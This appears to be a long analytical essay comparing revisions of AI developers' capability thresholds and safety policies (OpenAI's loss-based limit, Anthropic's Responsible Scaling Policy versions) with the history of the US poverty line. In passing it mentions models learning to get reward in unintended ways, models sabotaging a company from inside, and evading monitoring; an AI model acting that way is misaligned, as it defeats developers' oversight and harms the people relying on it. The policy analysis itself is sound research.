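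In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user offers a less dramatic explanation for the break. According to the user, OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years, and it may then have fixed the problem and benefited from two years of research at once. The user considers this the default explanation, not a certain one. If it is right, the fast rate reflects a period of catching up and is probably temporary.

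Under the proposal, developers would promise not to pass a common limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Pachocki does not give a value for the first limit, so it does not yet constrain anyone. In his commentary on the essay (2026), the education researcher Stephen Downes called it a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". That is harsh, since OpenAI gave up some commercial secrecy to publish the curve.

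Loss has advantages over compute and ordinary tests. If a more efficient method produces a better predictor with the same computation, the loss falls, so a limit on loss would not go out of date the way a limit of 10^26 operations would. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A test cannot measure further improvement once a model answers every question correctly, but loss can keep falling until it reaches the unpredictability of the text itself.

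The meaning of a given loss is much less clear. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Orshansky could calculate an income from a food plan because she knew what the food cost. No one can similarly calculate whether a dangerous ability corresponds to a loss of 0.75 or 0.70, so for now any limit would have to be extrapolated from past models.

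### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing his company's curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit: it does not reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and limiting it could push them towards more dangerous methods.

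The first objection is the best supported. The Japanese news site oaoage reproduced some of Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal index, where higher is better.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 15.5 points apart. A limit on loss could even rule out one model while allowing a more capable one. An agreement not to go below 0.89, for example, would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3.

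The difference between GPT-4o and o1 can't all be credited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers used more reinforcement learning at about the same time as their models began to write out long chains of reasoning and use more computation for each answer. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a programming test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, which suggests that the gains depend partly on how people use a model. A limit on loss would miss all of these improvements, so it hardly matters here how much each change contributed. Kaplan also compares three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses, and their scores rise from 130 to 140.

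The mismatch can also go the other way. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has tried to explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend this year while two capability indexes did not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. It presents this in a lightly reviewed research note, so the explanation is less certain than the mismatch itself. If the hypothesis holds up, a given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability, even within one company.

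The second objection is that developers can change the number. They could train on less code, for example, which would make their models worse at predicting a test made of code without making them equally worse at chemistry. A technical choice made for other reasons can also change it. Suppose a passage is 1,000 tokens long and a model's loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If the developer switches to tokens that are 10 percent longer, the passage has only 909 tokens, and the same total works out to 0.99 per token. The model predicts the passage as well as before but appears to have fallen back to the level of GPT-3.5.

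OpenAI changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published curve corrects for that. An uncorrected change to longer tokens would hide some progress between the two models. Developers could avoid the problem by reporting loss per character, but they would still have to agree on a common text. Each company now uses its own code, which may be easier or harder to predict than a rival's, so a common limit of 0.75 would mean something different at each company. Kaplan argues for this reason that outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels.

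His third objection is that, once the limit applied, developers could keep their promise to stop improving the first stage of training and put the spare money and computation into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, and the model may learn to get the reward in ways its developers did not intend. Lorica adds that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods, so progress might jump as soon as they lifted the limit. Both predictions are plausible, but no one has tried such a limit, and a developer that could not improve its base models would presumably still progress more slowly than one that could.

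Pachocki wrote of limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so some of Kaplan's criticism applies to a simpler rule than the one Pachocki proposed. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two companies may be fairly close on this, but they would still have to decide how to combine the measures. If a developer has to stop only when every measure passes its limit, it can continue indefinitely by keeping one of them within its limit. If it has to stop when any measure passes its limit, GPT-4.5 would have triggered a loss limit of 0.89 and o3 would have triggered a capability limit of 145. This stricter rule would produce more false alarms, but a developer could no longer avoid it by shifting effort from one stage of training to the other.

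## Changing the outcome without openly moving the line

An agency can change how many people it counts as poor without moving the poverty line, for example by counting more things as income. Similarly, an AI developer can keep a capability threshold but change which attackers its safeguards have to stop. Such a change is strategic reinterpretation if it is meant to obtain a preferred result, and honest correction if it is meant to bring the threshold closer to what people care about. The same change can serve either purpose, and people often have both. Refusing a change can also be strategic, as when agencies rejected a revision in 1968 that their own experts had accepted.

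Outsiders can rarely observe anyone's purpose. They can compare the old wording with the new, look at the timing, and ask who gained.

### Renaming poverty in 1971

By June 1969 the Census Bureau had replaced "poverty" with "low income" in its plans for publishing the 1970 census. Some reviewers had complained that the Bureau should not publish figures based on value judgements, and the Bureau hoped the new term would be less objectionable. Two years later the executive branch made the same change in the Bureau's regular poverty reports. Fisher (1992), in *The Development of the Orshansky Poverty Thresholds*, found no direct connection between the two decisions.

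On May 7, 1971, the Census Bureau reported that poverty had risen in 1970, which some officials in the Nixon administration found politically embarrassing. The Bureau's June 24 report still used the word "poverty", but the next report in the series, in July, used "low income" instead.

On July 13, an interagency technical committee discussed the change from "poverty" to "low income." Supporters argued that "low income" was less value-laden and more accurate, because "poverty" suggests few assets and a risk of future hardship, while the statistic covers only current income. Opponents replied that after eight years "poverty" was becoming a technical term, and that dropping it could cause serious public relations problems. By October most of the technicians opposed the change, but the Bureau kept "low income" in its titles until 1975.

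The new name did not move anyone across the line, and readers who knew the two terms meant the same thing lost no information. The argument about accuracy was good, but it had been just as good before the poverty rate rose. The name changed only after the rise, which is the main reason to think accuracy did not drive the change.

### Counting benefits in the 1980s

The official measure counts only cash, so food stamps, housing subsidies and Medicaid do not lift anyone above the poverty line. This is a fault because the measure treats two families with the same wages as equally poor even if one also gets $2,000 worth of food stamps and can buy more. A government could spend billions of dollars on food for poor families without lowering the official poverty rate.

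In the 1980s some officials and researchers proposed counting such benefits as income while leaving the thresholds alone. David Stockman, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, publicly supported this in late 1983. He wanted to count benefits at their market value, which gave the highest figure of the methods then under discussion.

The difficulty is that Orshansky's multiplier came from the cash incomes of average families, who also receive benefits that are not cash, such as health insurance from an employer. In the invented example from earlier, an average family had $6,000 and spent $2,000 on food, so the multiplier was three, and a food plan of $1,040 gave a poverty line of $3,120. Suppose the average family also has health insurance worth $1,000:

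($6,000 + $1,000) ÷ $2,000 = 3.5

$1,040 × 3.5 = $3,640

A poor family with $2,900 in cash and $600 in benefits has $3,500 in total, which is above the old line of $3,120 but below the consistent line of $3,640. If analysts count benefits in the family's income but not in the line, the family is no longer counted as poor, but only because of that mismatch.

A federal subcommittee had stated this principle in 1973, well before the dispute, but Fisher observes that those who wanted to count benefits generally ignored it. Medical benefits caused the most trouble. If insurance were counted at market value, a policy worth $3,200 would lift a family with no cash above a poverty line of $3,120, even though the family could not buy food with the policy.

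The government's handling of the question increased suspicion. In 1984 the Census Bureau chose eight economists to advise on valuing benefits and planned a single meeting, closed to the public and the press. A congressman and several anti-poverty groups sued to open the meeting, and the Bureau cancelled it. At a larger conference in December 1985, most participants agreed that the thresholds would have to change if medical care counted as income.

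The official definition stayed the same, but the Bureau published "experimental" estimates beside it, one set that counted benefits and another that used a different price index. Both showed less poverty. Publishing them separately let readers see the effect of each method without changing the official count, but the methods could still be flawed. In 1995 the National Academy of Sciences panel said the Bureau should discontinue estimates that added health insurance to income without allowing for medical needs in the thresholds.

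### A slower price index in 2019

In May 2019 the Office of Management and Budget asked for comments on which price index should be used to update the poverty thresholds. One candidate was the chained Consumer Price Index, which accounts for shoppers switching to cheaper goods and tends to rise a little more slowly than the index in use. The office did not ask for comments on the poverty guidelines, although they are based on the thresholds and used to determine who gets help.

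The effect would have been small at first and then accumulated. If an index rises by 0.2 percentage points a year less than the old one, after ten years the line is about 2 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, or about $660 on the 2025 threshold for a family of four. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities estimated that by the tenth year more than 300,000 children would lose coverage from Medicaid or the Children's Health Insurance Program, and more than 250,000 adults would lose Medicaid. The administration did not adopt a new index, and the thresholds still follow the old one.

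The technical case for the chained index was respectable. Many economists consider it a better guide to the average cost of living, although prices may rise faster for poor families than for average ones. The bigger problem was that the office proposed to correct only one of the measure's known faults. Its request left out updates to the food plan and the multiplier, which would have raised the line. Officials can move a threshold a long way through corrections that are each sound if they choose only those that move it in one direction.

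### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a set of safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. Eight days earlier, a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had changed who those safeguards had to stop. The footnote concerns insiders, meaning employees who might steal the weights or help someone else do so.

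| Possible thief | Version 2.1, March 2025 | Version 2.2, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee without access to systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employee who has such access or can request it | Not explicitly excluded | Excluded |
| Employee working for or controlled by a state | Excluded if "highly sophisticated" | Excluded |

The main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers the standard covered. Anthropic said only in the footnote that this no longer included the employees best placed to steal the weights. It called the change a "minor revision" in its update log.

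The company gave a reason for each of the two dangers that required ASL-3 security. For weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets any user past the safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the overall risk. For automated research, the danger was a model sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require theft.

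The second reason is convincing, but the first is weaker. The small number of possible thieves is not very reassuring, because one employee who posted the weights online would also give many people an unguarded model. Anthropic may still have been right that a jailbreak was more likely.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and later led the rewriting of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls that staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company probably met even without some of the new controls it built. With the footnote, Anthropic settled this disagreement in favour of the achievable reading just before it had to comply, which makes the timing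 look worse.

### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Version 2.2 also had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic planned to rule out that capability with an easier test, on software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

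By February 2026, most of the automated tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. In the model's system card, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its own staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so.

At first, three people said this was likely within three months, and two said it was already possible. Some of the five also gave answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task. Anthropic contacted all five, and each had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

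Checking only the "yes" answers biases the result, even though it is reasonable to check answers that look inconsistent. Suppose two of the five people who said yes had misunderstood the question, and so had two of the eleven who said no. The correct count would still be five, but if the company contacts only the first group, it finds two mistakes and reports a count of three. The people it contacted also worked for the company and could guess which answer would be more convenient.

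But Anthropic gained little from the result. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case explaining how it had reduced the risks from models that pursue the wrong goals. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on February 10 anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. The survey was weak evidence, but Anthropic took many of the precautions that a different result would have required.

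### Clauses about competitors

Several frameworks let a developer lower its safeguards if a competitor goes without them. The idea dates from the first frameworks. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) suggested such a clause so that cautious companies would not fall behind reckless ones. The table compares METR's suggestion with three clauses that companies adopted. Williams and Freund quote both of Anthropic's clauses.

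| Clause | When the developer may loosen its safeguards | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Other developers' progress is unacceptably dangerous, and it has tried everything else | Tell staff, board and authorities that its own progress is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe | Consult government authorities and make its case in public as far as possible |
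| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes or is about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the change in risk, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the other developer |

OpenAI must also judge that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind, in a looser version, says that its adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

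Under these clauses, a model that crosses the same threshold with the same test results can need weaker protection because of something another company did. The argument for this is sound, since withholding a model achieves little if everyone can use an equally dangerous one. But each company judges whether its competitors' safeguards are comparable, usually without seeing them in detail, and it saves money if it decides they are not.

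The clauses can also interact. Suppose one developer blocks 50 percent of dangerous requests and another blocks 95 percent. The second could drop to 60 percent and still be the more protective of the two, and a third could then cite both to justify weakening its own safeguards. OpenAI's condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but someone at OpenAI has to apply it. METR's version also guarded against misuse by requiring a company that wanted to use the clause to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was doing something dangerous.

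### From commitments to recommendations

Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, kept capability thresholds but changed what happens when a model crosses them.

The largest change was to security. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress required, at a minimum, protection against theft by states. Anthropic expected to require the same for a model that could greatly help a state's weapons programme. In version 3.0, Anthropic only recommends that level of protection to the industry as a whole and no longer promises to reach it alone. The existing ASL-3 protections stayed in place.

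The company also dropped the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, two weeks after reporting that this capability was becoming harder to rule out. Williams and Freund note that the company removed radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations from the policy without explanation.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in safety rules, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that called the strictest level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Choosing an open revision over a quiet reinterpretation counts in its favour, even for people who dislike the result.

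### The defence of version 3.0

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and takes significant responsibility for the company's new one. He argues that the old version had begun to distort the company's judgement. Its leaders thought models would quite possibly cross the next thresholds within two years, and the company had no plausible way to build the required defences in that time without something like a pause. Staff therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

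He also argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably do little good. The company's evidence on biological risk was still inconclusive nine months after it applied ASL-3 protections. He expects that if Anthropic stopped work while the evidence was inconclusive, it would look alarmist and its competitors would speed up.

He says the change was made when it was because the old policy was doing harm every day. He also argues that waiting until the last possible moment, which might have come soon, would have sent a worse signal. He had been pressing for the change since February 2025. He wants people to judge a revision by its content: "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons".

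Karnofsky believes that without the old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. He concludes from this that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The new policy accordingly includes a public roadmap of safety goals, which the company can miss without having to stop development.

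Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but came to support it with reservations. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, and fallen behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise and used its competitor clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer to a commitment the company would not follow. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

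### What the critics object to

The fiercest criticism came in replies to the copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forwhere many AI safety researchers write. One commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. The objection is that a promise to pause is worth something only if the company cannot withdraw it when a pause becomes likely. Another commenter accepted that details would change as the company learned, but objected to removing the link between a danger and a required response, which had been the purpose of the policy.

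Karnofsky replied that he had always expected fundamental changes and had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Version 2.2 supports the critics here. In it, Anthropic wrote that it would "pause training" in certain cases until ASL-3 security was in place, and that it believed the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". It published this three months after Karnofsky had begun pressing for a change. Anthropic may have meant only the ASL-3 safeguards, since the higher levels were still mostly undefined, but it did not say so.

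Under the European Code of Practice, companies may go ahead with a model only if they determine, using their own frameworks, that its risks are acceptable. A company that loosens its framework may therefore loosen its legal duty as well. Anthropic now has a separate document for legal compliance, which reduces the problem, but other companies may not have one.

Commenters also raised Karnofsky's financial interest. He is married to one of Anthropic's founders and stands to gain when the company sells shares to the public. That is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it does not make them wrong.

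Later events partly support both sides. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. In November, it declared that it had. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that the company would find it easier to admit crossing a line if the consequences were smaller. But the current threshold is based on the one for dramatic acceleration in version 2.2. If that version had still been in force, Anthropic would probably have needed security against state-level theft around then. Critics can fairly say that the company removed this requirement about nine months before it would have applied.

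### Rewordings from 3.0 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The threshold for automated research changed the most. In version 3.0 it covered a model that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) ruled out that reading in April.

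Anthropic then made two edits in July that made the threshold harder to cross. Progress already had to be twice as fast as the company would expect without AI's help. The first edit required it also to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate the company had seen without such help. The second required that a continuing trend seem "likely" to bring further acceleration, where previously it was enough that the trend could.

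A small example shows how much the first edit can matter. Suppose the best rate before AI contributed much was 10 points a year on some index of capability. Good ideas have since become scarcer, so the company would now expect only 6 points without AI, but with AI it gets 15:

15 ÷ 6 = 2.5

15 ÷ 10 = 1.5

The doubling has happened under the April wording but not under the July wording. Anthropic's reason for the edit, that it wanted to detect only the start of runaway progress, is sensible. But the company made the edit when its models were already close to the threshold, and a week later it had models that METR thought might plausibly have crossed it. If the edit was meant to avoid the threshold, it did not work for long, since Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later.

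In May, the company widened the range of weapons covered by its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but raised the level of help a model must provide to cross it. The April version covered damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, and the new one also covers comparable damage. But a model must now be able to replace a scarce, world-leading specialist, where before it only had to help an expert team significantly, so fewer models cross the threshold. The company had admitted in April that the older wording, read literally, covered many existing models. A threshold that nearly every model crosses is not useful, but rewriting it is also easier than applying stronger safeguards to all of them.

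Other edits clearly tightened the policy or hardly affected it. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside review of its risk reports. By July it had renamed "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" as "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" without changing the definition. Unlike the renaming of poverty, this did not make the heading sound milder. The July version also narrowed the group that sees the complete risk reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the information was highly sensitive.

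### Four questions about a changed rule

Four questions help sort these cases. Was the old rule about to bind? Who gains from the change? Would people have accepted the reason before they knew whom it would help? And would the same reason apply to a change that tightened the rule? The answers below are inferences from the published record, not findings about anyone's motives.

| | Excluding insiders, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
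|---|---|---|
| Was the old rule about to bind? | Yes, within eight days | Probably, within two years |
| Who gains? | Anthropic, which could release Opus 4 without stopping such insiders | Anthropic, which could keep developing without a pause |
| Would people have accepted the reason beforehand? | Probably | Some would have |
| Would it apply equally if it tightened the rule? | In principle | On paper, but with a higher standard of proof |

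Every security standard leaves out some attackers, and in 2024 Anthropic could have excluded employees with access to the weights without much protest, so the content of the change is fairly easy to defend. But the published reason didn't depend on anything the company learned in May 2025. It had the same information about jailbreaks and the number of its employees when it wrote the previous version six weeks earlier. Because the reason was available all along but appeared in the week before the rule took effect, it looks more like a way to comply than a discovery. The same reasoning could tighten the rule if Anthropic came to think that a single leak could arm many people, but there is no sign that it considered this.

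Version 3.0 does better on timing, because Karnofsky began arguing for it a year in advance and the company explained openly what it was giving up. His main reason was also partly public from the start, since METR had warned in 2023 about cautious companies falling behind and Anthropic's first policy already had a narrow exception. But many of the policy's supporters evidently believed that the company would pause alone if it had to, and they would not have accepted the reason if Anthropic had stated it as plainly then.

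The new policy partly answers the fourth question. If competitors' behaviour justifies weaker safeguards, then better behaviour should require stronger ones, and Anthropic promises to delay development in two such situations: when it has a clear lead, and when all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their most capable models are safe and Anthropic cannot yet match them. However, it has to act only if there is "clear evidence" of the lead or "strong evidence" about the competitors, yet it loosened its commitments to prepare for a situation that, by its own account, had "not yet arisen".

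## Keeping records and scheduling revisions

It is easier to judge whether a change to a threshold was an honest correction if someone wrote down the reasons at the time. Fisher found memos and minutes from the failed revision of 1968 that recorded which agencies went back on their agreement and how officials explained it in private. He found no record of any discussion about the change of price index around 1980, and had to work out even the date. He recalculated the published thresholds and found that those for 1978 had risen with the old version of the Consumer Price Index and those for 1979 with the new one. He then used the publication dates of two Census Bureau reports to narrow the date of the decision to between November 1979 and October 1980.

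This arithmetic shows what changed but not why. In a January 1979 note, the Census Bureau explained that the new index had no comparable figures for 1977, so the Bureau may have planned the switch and waited a year. It may also have copied a similar decision about its median income figures. Either reason would have been sensible, and a one-sentence record would have settled the question.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded a similarly small choice much better in 2026. A government shutdown had stopped it from collecting prices for October 2025, so it estimated that month's index from those for September and November. Its *2025 Research Supplemental Poverty Measure Thresholds* (2026) explains the method and shows that applying it to consumer prices in general gives inflation of 2.70 percent for the year instead of the official 2.63 percent.

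### What a threshold's file should contain

The history of the poverty line suggests six things to record about a threshold. The last column applies them to the invented biological weapons threshold used earlier, which has a developer act once people with the model score 1.7 times as high as people without it.

| Entry | What happened with the poverty line | What an AI developer might write |
|---|---|---|
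| Purpose | A measure for a study of children became the national definition of poverty | Decides whether a model needs safeguards against biological misuse before release |
| Rejected alternatives | Orshansky published a higher set of thresholds, which the government did not adopt | Comparing each model with last year's, which would hide gradual increases |
| Sensitivity | Two reasonable changes together would have more than doubled the line | At 1.5, two more of our models would have crossed; at 2, one fewer |
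| Known errors | The multiplier came from after-tax income, but the Census Bureau counts income before tax | The trial tests written plans and no laboratory work |
| Decision-makers | No one knows who chose the new price index | Who approved the threshold, who objected, and when |
| Permitted uses | Programmes came to depend on a line reserved for statistics | Not for ranking companies or judging cyber risk |

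The sensitivity entry would be the hardest for outsiders to reconstruct, because only the developer can rerun a test on its unreleased models. For the poverty line, anyone with Orshansky's article can try a different multiplier.

The list of uses needs regular updating because other people create new ones. In 1971, an interagency committee considering whether to drop the word "poverty" asked agencies where their laws and rules used the term. It finished its report on these uses in June 1972, three years after the definition became official. An AI developer should know which laws, contracts and rival frameworks refer to its threshold before proposing a change.

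People write less candidly in a public file because they expect outsiders to read it. Fisher's best evidence came from internal papers. *Benchmarking the NRC-Based Income and Poverty Measures* (1998), a draft White House memo that survives in an archive, lists "political cover" among the advantages of some options. That phrase would probably not have appeared in a press release.

A developer could publish the six entries immediately and release the minutes after a fixed delay, such as three years. It would have to keep some details of biological tests secret for longer. Even if the public entries gave only the official reasons, their dates would let readers check whether the developer had given a reason before it became useful.

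### Proposals for regular revision

In 1990 the Council of Economic Advisers said that the government revised most major statistical series every five years but had not significantly revised the poverty measure in more than 25 years. By then officials already had at least two workable designs for a revision.

In 1967, Merriam suggested two concurrent indexes, one adjusted only for prices and the other for both prices and productivity. The committee that met in 1968 and 1969 adopted only a price adjustment.

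In 1973, an interagency subcommittee recommended recalculating the poverty line every ten years from a current food plan and a current multiplier, then using the new thresholds to recalculate the previous ten years of poverty figures. After a revision in 1983, for example, readers could have compared 1983 with 1973 on the same basis. They could also have compared the old and new figures for those years to see the revision's effect. The subcommittee thought the first update could follow the revision of the economy food plan due in 1974. The Office of Management and Budget received the recommendation in September 1973, but the definition stayed the same.

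Recalculating the past in this way is a form of bridging, which means applying the old and new versions of a threshold to the same cases. But ten-year revisions produce large jumps. If the line has to rise 1 percent a year faster than prices to keep up with living standards, the adjustment after ten years is 10.5 percent on top of inflation (1.01^10 = 1.105). Officials refused a smaller increase, of 8 percent, in 1968.

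The National Academy of Sciences panel of 1995 wanted to avoid what it called a "disruptive readjustment" by making the change a little at a time. The Panel on Poverty and Family Assistance's *Measuring Poverty* proposed the following calculation for a family of two adults and two children:

1. Find out what such families spend on food, clothing and shelter, and take the amount at the 30th to 35th percentile, somewhat below the median.
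2. Multiply by 1.15 to 1.25 to allow for other needs.
3. Repeat the calculation every year with the latest three years of data.

For 1992, the low end of the panel's proposed range was $11,950 × 1.15, or about $13,700, and the high end was $12,720 × 1.25, or $15,900. The official threshold of $14,228 falls within that range, but the comparison is misleading because the panel also wanted to subtract taxes, work expenses and medical costs from a family's income. Fisher reports that the proposed line was 14 to 33 percent above the official one after allowing for these deductions.

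In addition to the formula, the panel recommended reviewing the whole method every ten years and running the old and new series side by side after any change. It also wanted the Census Bureau to publish a second set of poverty rates for several years, using the new thresholds adjusted only for prices. This brought back Merriam's price-only index after 28 years, now as a check on the main index.

Many participants at a later workshop supported the annual updates, according to the National Research Council's *Experimental Poverty Measures* (2005). The main advantage is that nobody has to win a political argument to raise the line each time living standards rise. The drawback is that the poverty rate can change either because families have less money or because the line has moved, and a reader who sees only the rate cannot tell which.

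### A new method with the old poverty rate

A new measure changes both who counts as poor and how many people do. In 1998 White House officials considered separating the two by "benchmarking", which means choosing the new line so that the overall poverty rate matches the old one in a chosen year. The memo compares the results for 1996:

| 1996 | Official measure | New method, benchmarked | New method, panel's lowest line | New method, middle of panel's range |
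|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line for two adults and two children | $15,911 | $13,698 | $14,840 | $16,002 |
| Everyone | 13.7% | 13.7% | 15.8% | 18.0% |
| Children | 20.5% | 18.1% | 20.9% | 23.8% |
| Elderly people | 10.8% | 15.6% | 18.0% | 20.4% |

When the overall poverty rate is held at 13.7 percent, the new method raises the rate for elderly people by nearly half and lowers it for children, because it counts resources and needs differently. The rise in the overall rate from 13.7 to 18.0 percent comes from choosing a higher line.

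The memo gives good arguments for and against benchmarking. Benchmarking focuses attention on how poverty is distributed, which experts consider the more objective result, and makes the transition easier. But it required a line at about the 25th percentile of spending, below the panel's range. The memo also notes that it is odd to use the poverty rate from a flawed method to set a key part of a better one.

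Benchmarking is more convincing as a step in an explanation than as a final answer. An agency can first show how the new method changes the results when the rate is held at its old level, then argue separately for moving the line.

### The Supplemental Poverty Measure since 2011

When the Census Bureau began publishing the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM) in 2011, it kept the official measure beside it. The agencies meant the SPM to change as data and research improved, and Wimer and colleagues identify three breaks in the series where direct comparison is difficult:

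- 2013: the survey asked new questions about income.
- 2017: the Census Bureau changed the system it uses to process the answers.
- 2019: the thresholds changed in several ways. They now include home internet and the value of benefits such as food assistance, and they start from a different point in the distribution of spending.

The first two breaks were in the survey that both measures use, so freezing a definition does not guarantee a consistent series. For the third break, the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated revised thresholds for researchers to apply to earlier data. The Census Bureau did something similar this year when it adopted new population estimates for weighting its survey. *Effect of Vintage 2025 Population Controls* (2026) examines how the new estimates change the 2024 figures, so readers can separate that effect from a real change in poverty.

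In 2023 another National Academies panel proposed renaming the SPM the Principal Poverty Measure, arguing that it had in many ways supplanted the official one. The panel also proposed adding the cost of health insurance and childcare to the thresholds, and counting insurance and childcare subsidies as resources. The SPM subtracts only what families pay for medical care, so an uninsured family that avoids the doctor can seem better off than it is. Wimer and colleagues write that, as of March 2026, the Census Bureau was still studying whether and when to make these changes.

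Within a week of the panel's report, Scott Winship, a poverty researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, attacked it in *A New National Academies Report on Poverty Is Marred by Ideological Group-Think* (2023). A scheduled expert review does not settle a dispute if one side distrusts the choice of experts.

The drawback of annual updates is now visible. Since 2022, the official poverty rate has fallen while the Supplemental Poverty Measure rate has risen or stayed about the same. The Census Bureau's *How Updating Annual Poverty Thresholds Impacts Poverty Rates* (2025) attributes the different trends largely to how the thresholds change, and much less to families' resources.

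A Census Bureau working paper, *Simplifying SPM Poverty Thresholds* (2026), tests a compromise close to the 1973 proposal. The method updates the thresholds for living standards only in 2010 and 2020, and adjusts them for prices between updates. It gives a poverty rate of 11.3 percent for 2024, instead of the 12.9 percent published at the time. Since the Great Recession, poverty has fallen by 26 percent under this method and by 14 percent under the published measure. The paper presents the method as research, not as a planned change.

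Both versions use the same idea of poverty and differ mainly in how often the line is reset. A review schedule can therefore affect the result as much as the original choice of cut-off, so the threshold's file should include the schedule and the reasons for it.

### The correction of 2026

On July 17, 2026, the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it would reissue its SPM estimates for 2019 to 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which calculates the thresholds, had found errors in the computer code that estimated the value of benefits such as food assistance. The errors dated from the 2021 changes of method, when the agencies added those benefits to the thresholds to correct a conceptual mismatch between thresholds and resources.

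The correction also lowered the starting point for the thresholds from 83 to 82 percent of median spending on basic needs. *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) reports that the revision lowered the poverty rates for 2019 to 2023 by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points and raised the 2024 rate from 12.9 to 13.0 percent. The largest of these changes amounts to about a million people but barely affects the trend.

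The agencies handled the error well once they found it. They announced it the day they published the corrected thresholds, and the Census Bureau released the new rates in August, before its annual report. The Bureau also attached a note to its existing report on 2024, *Poverty in the United States*, so that people who find the old figures will know about the new ones.

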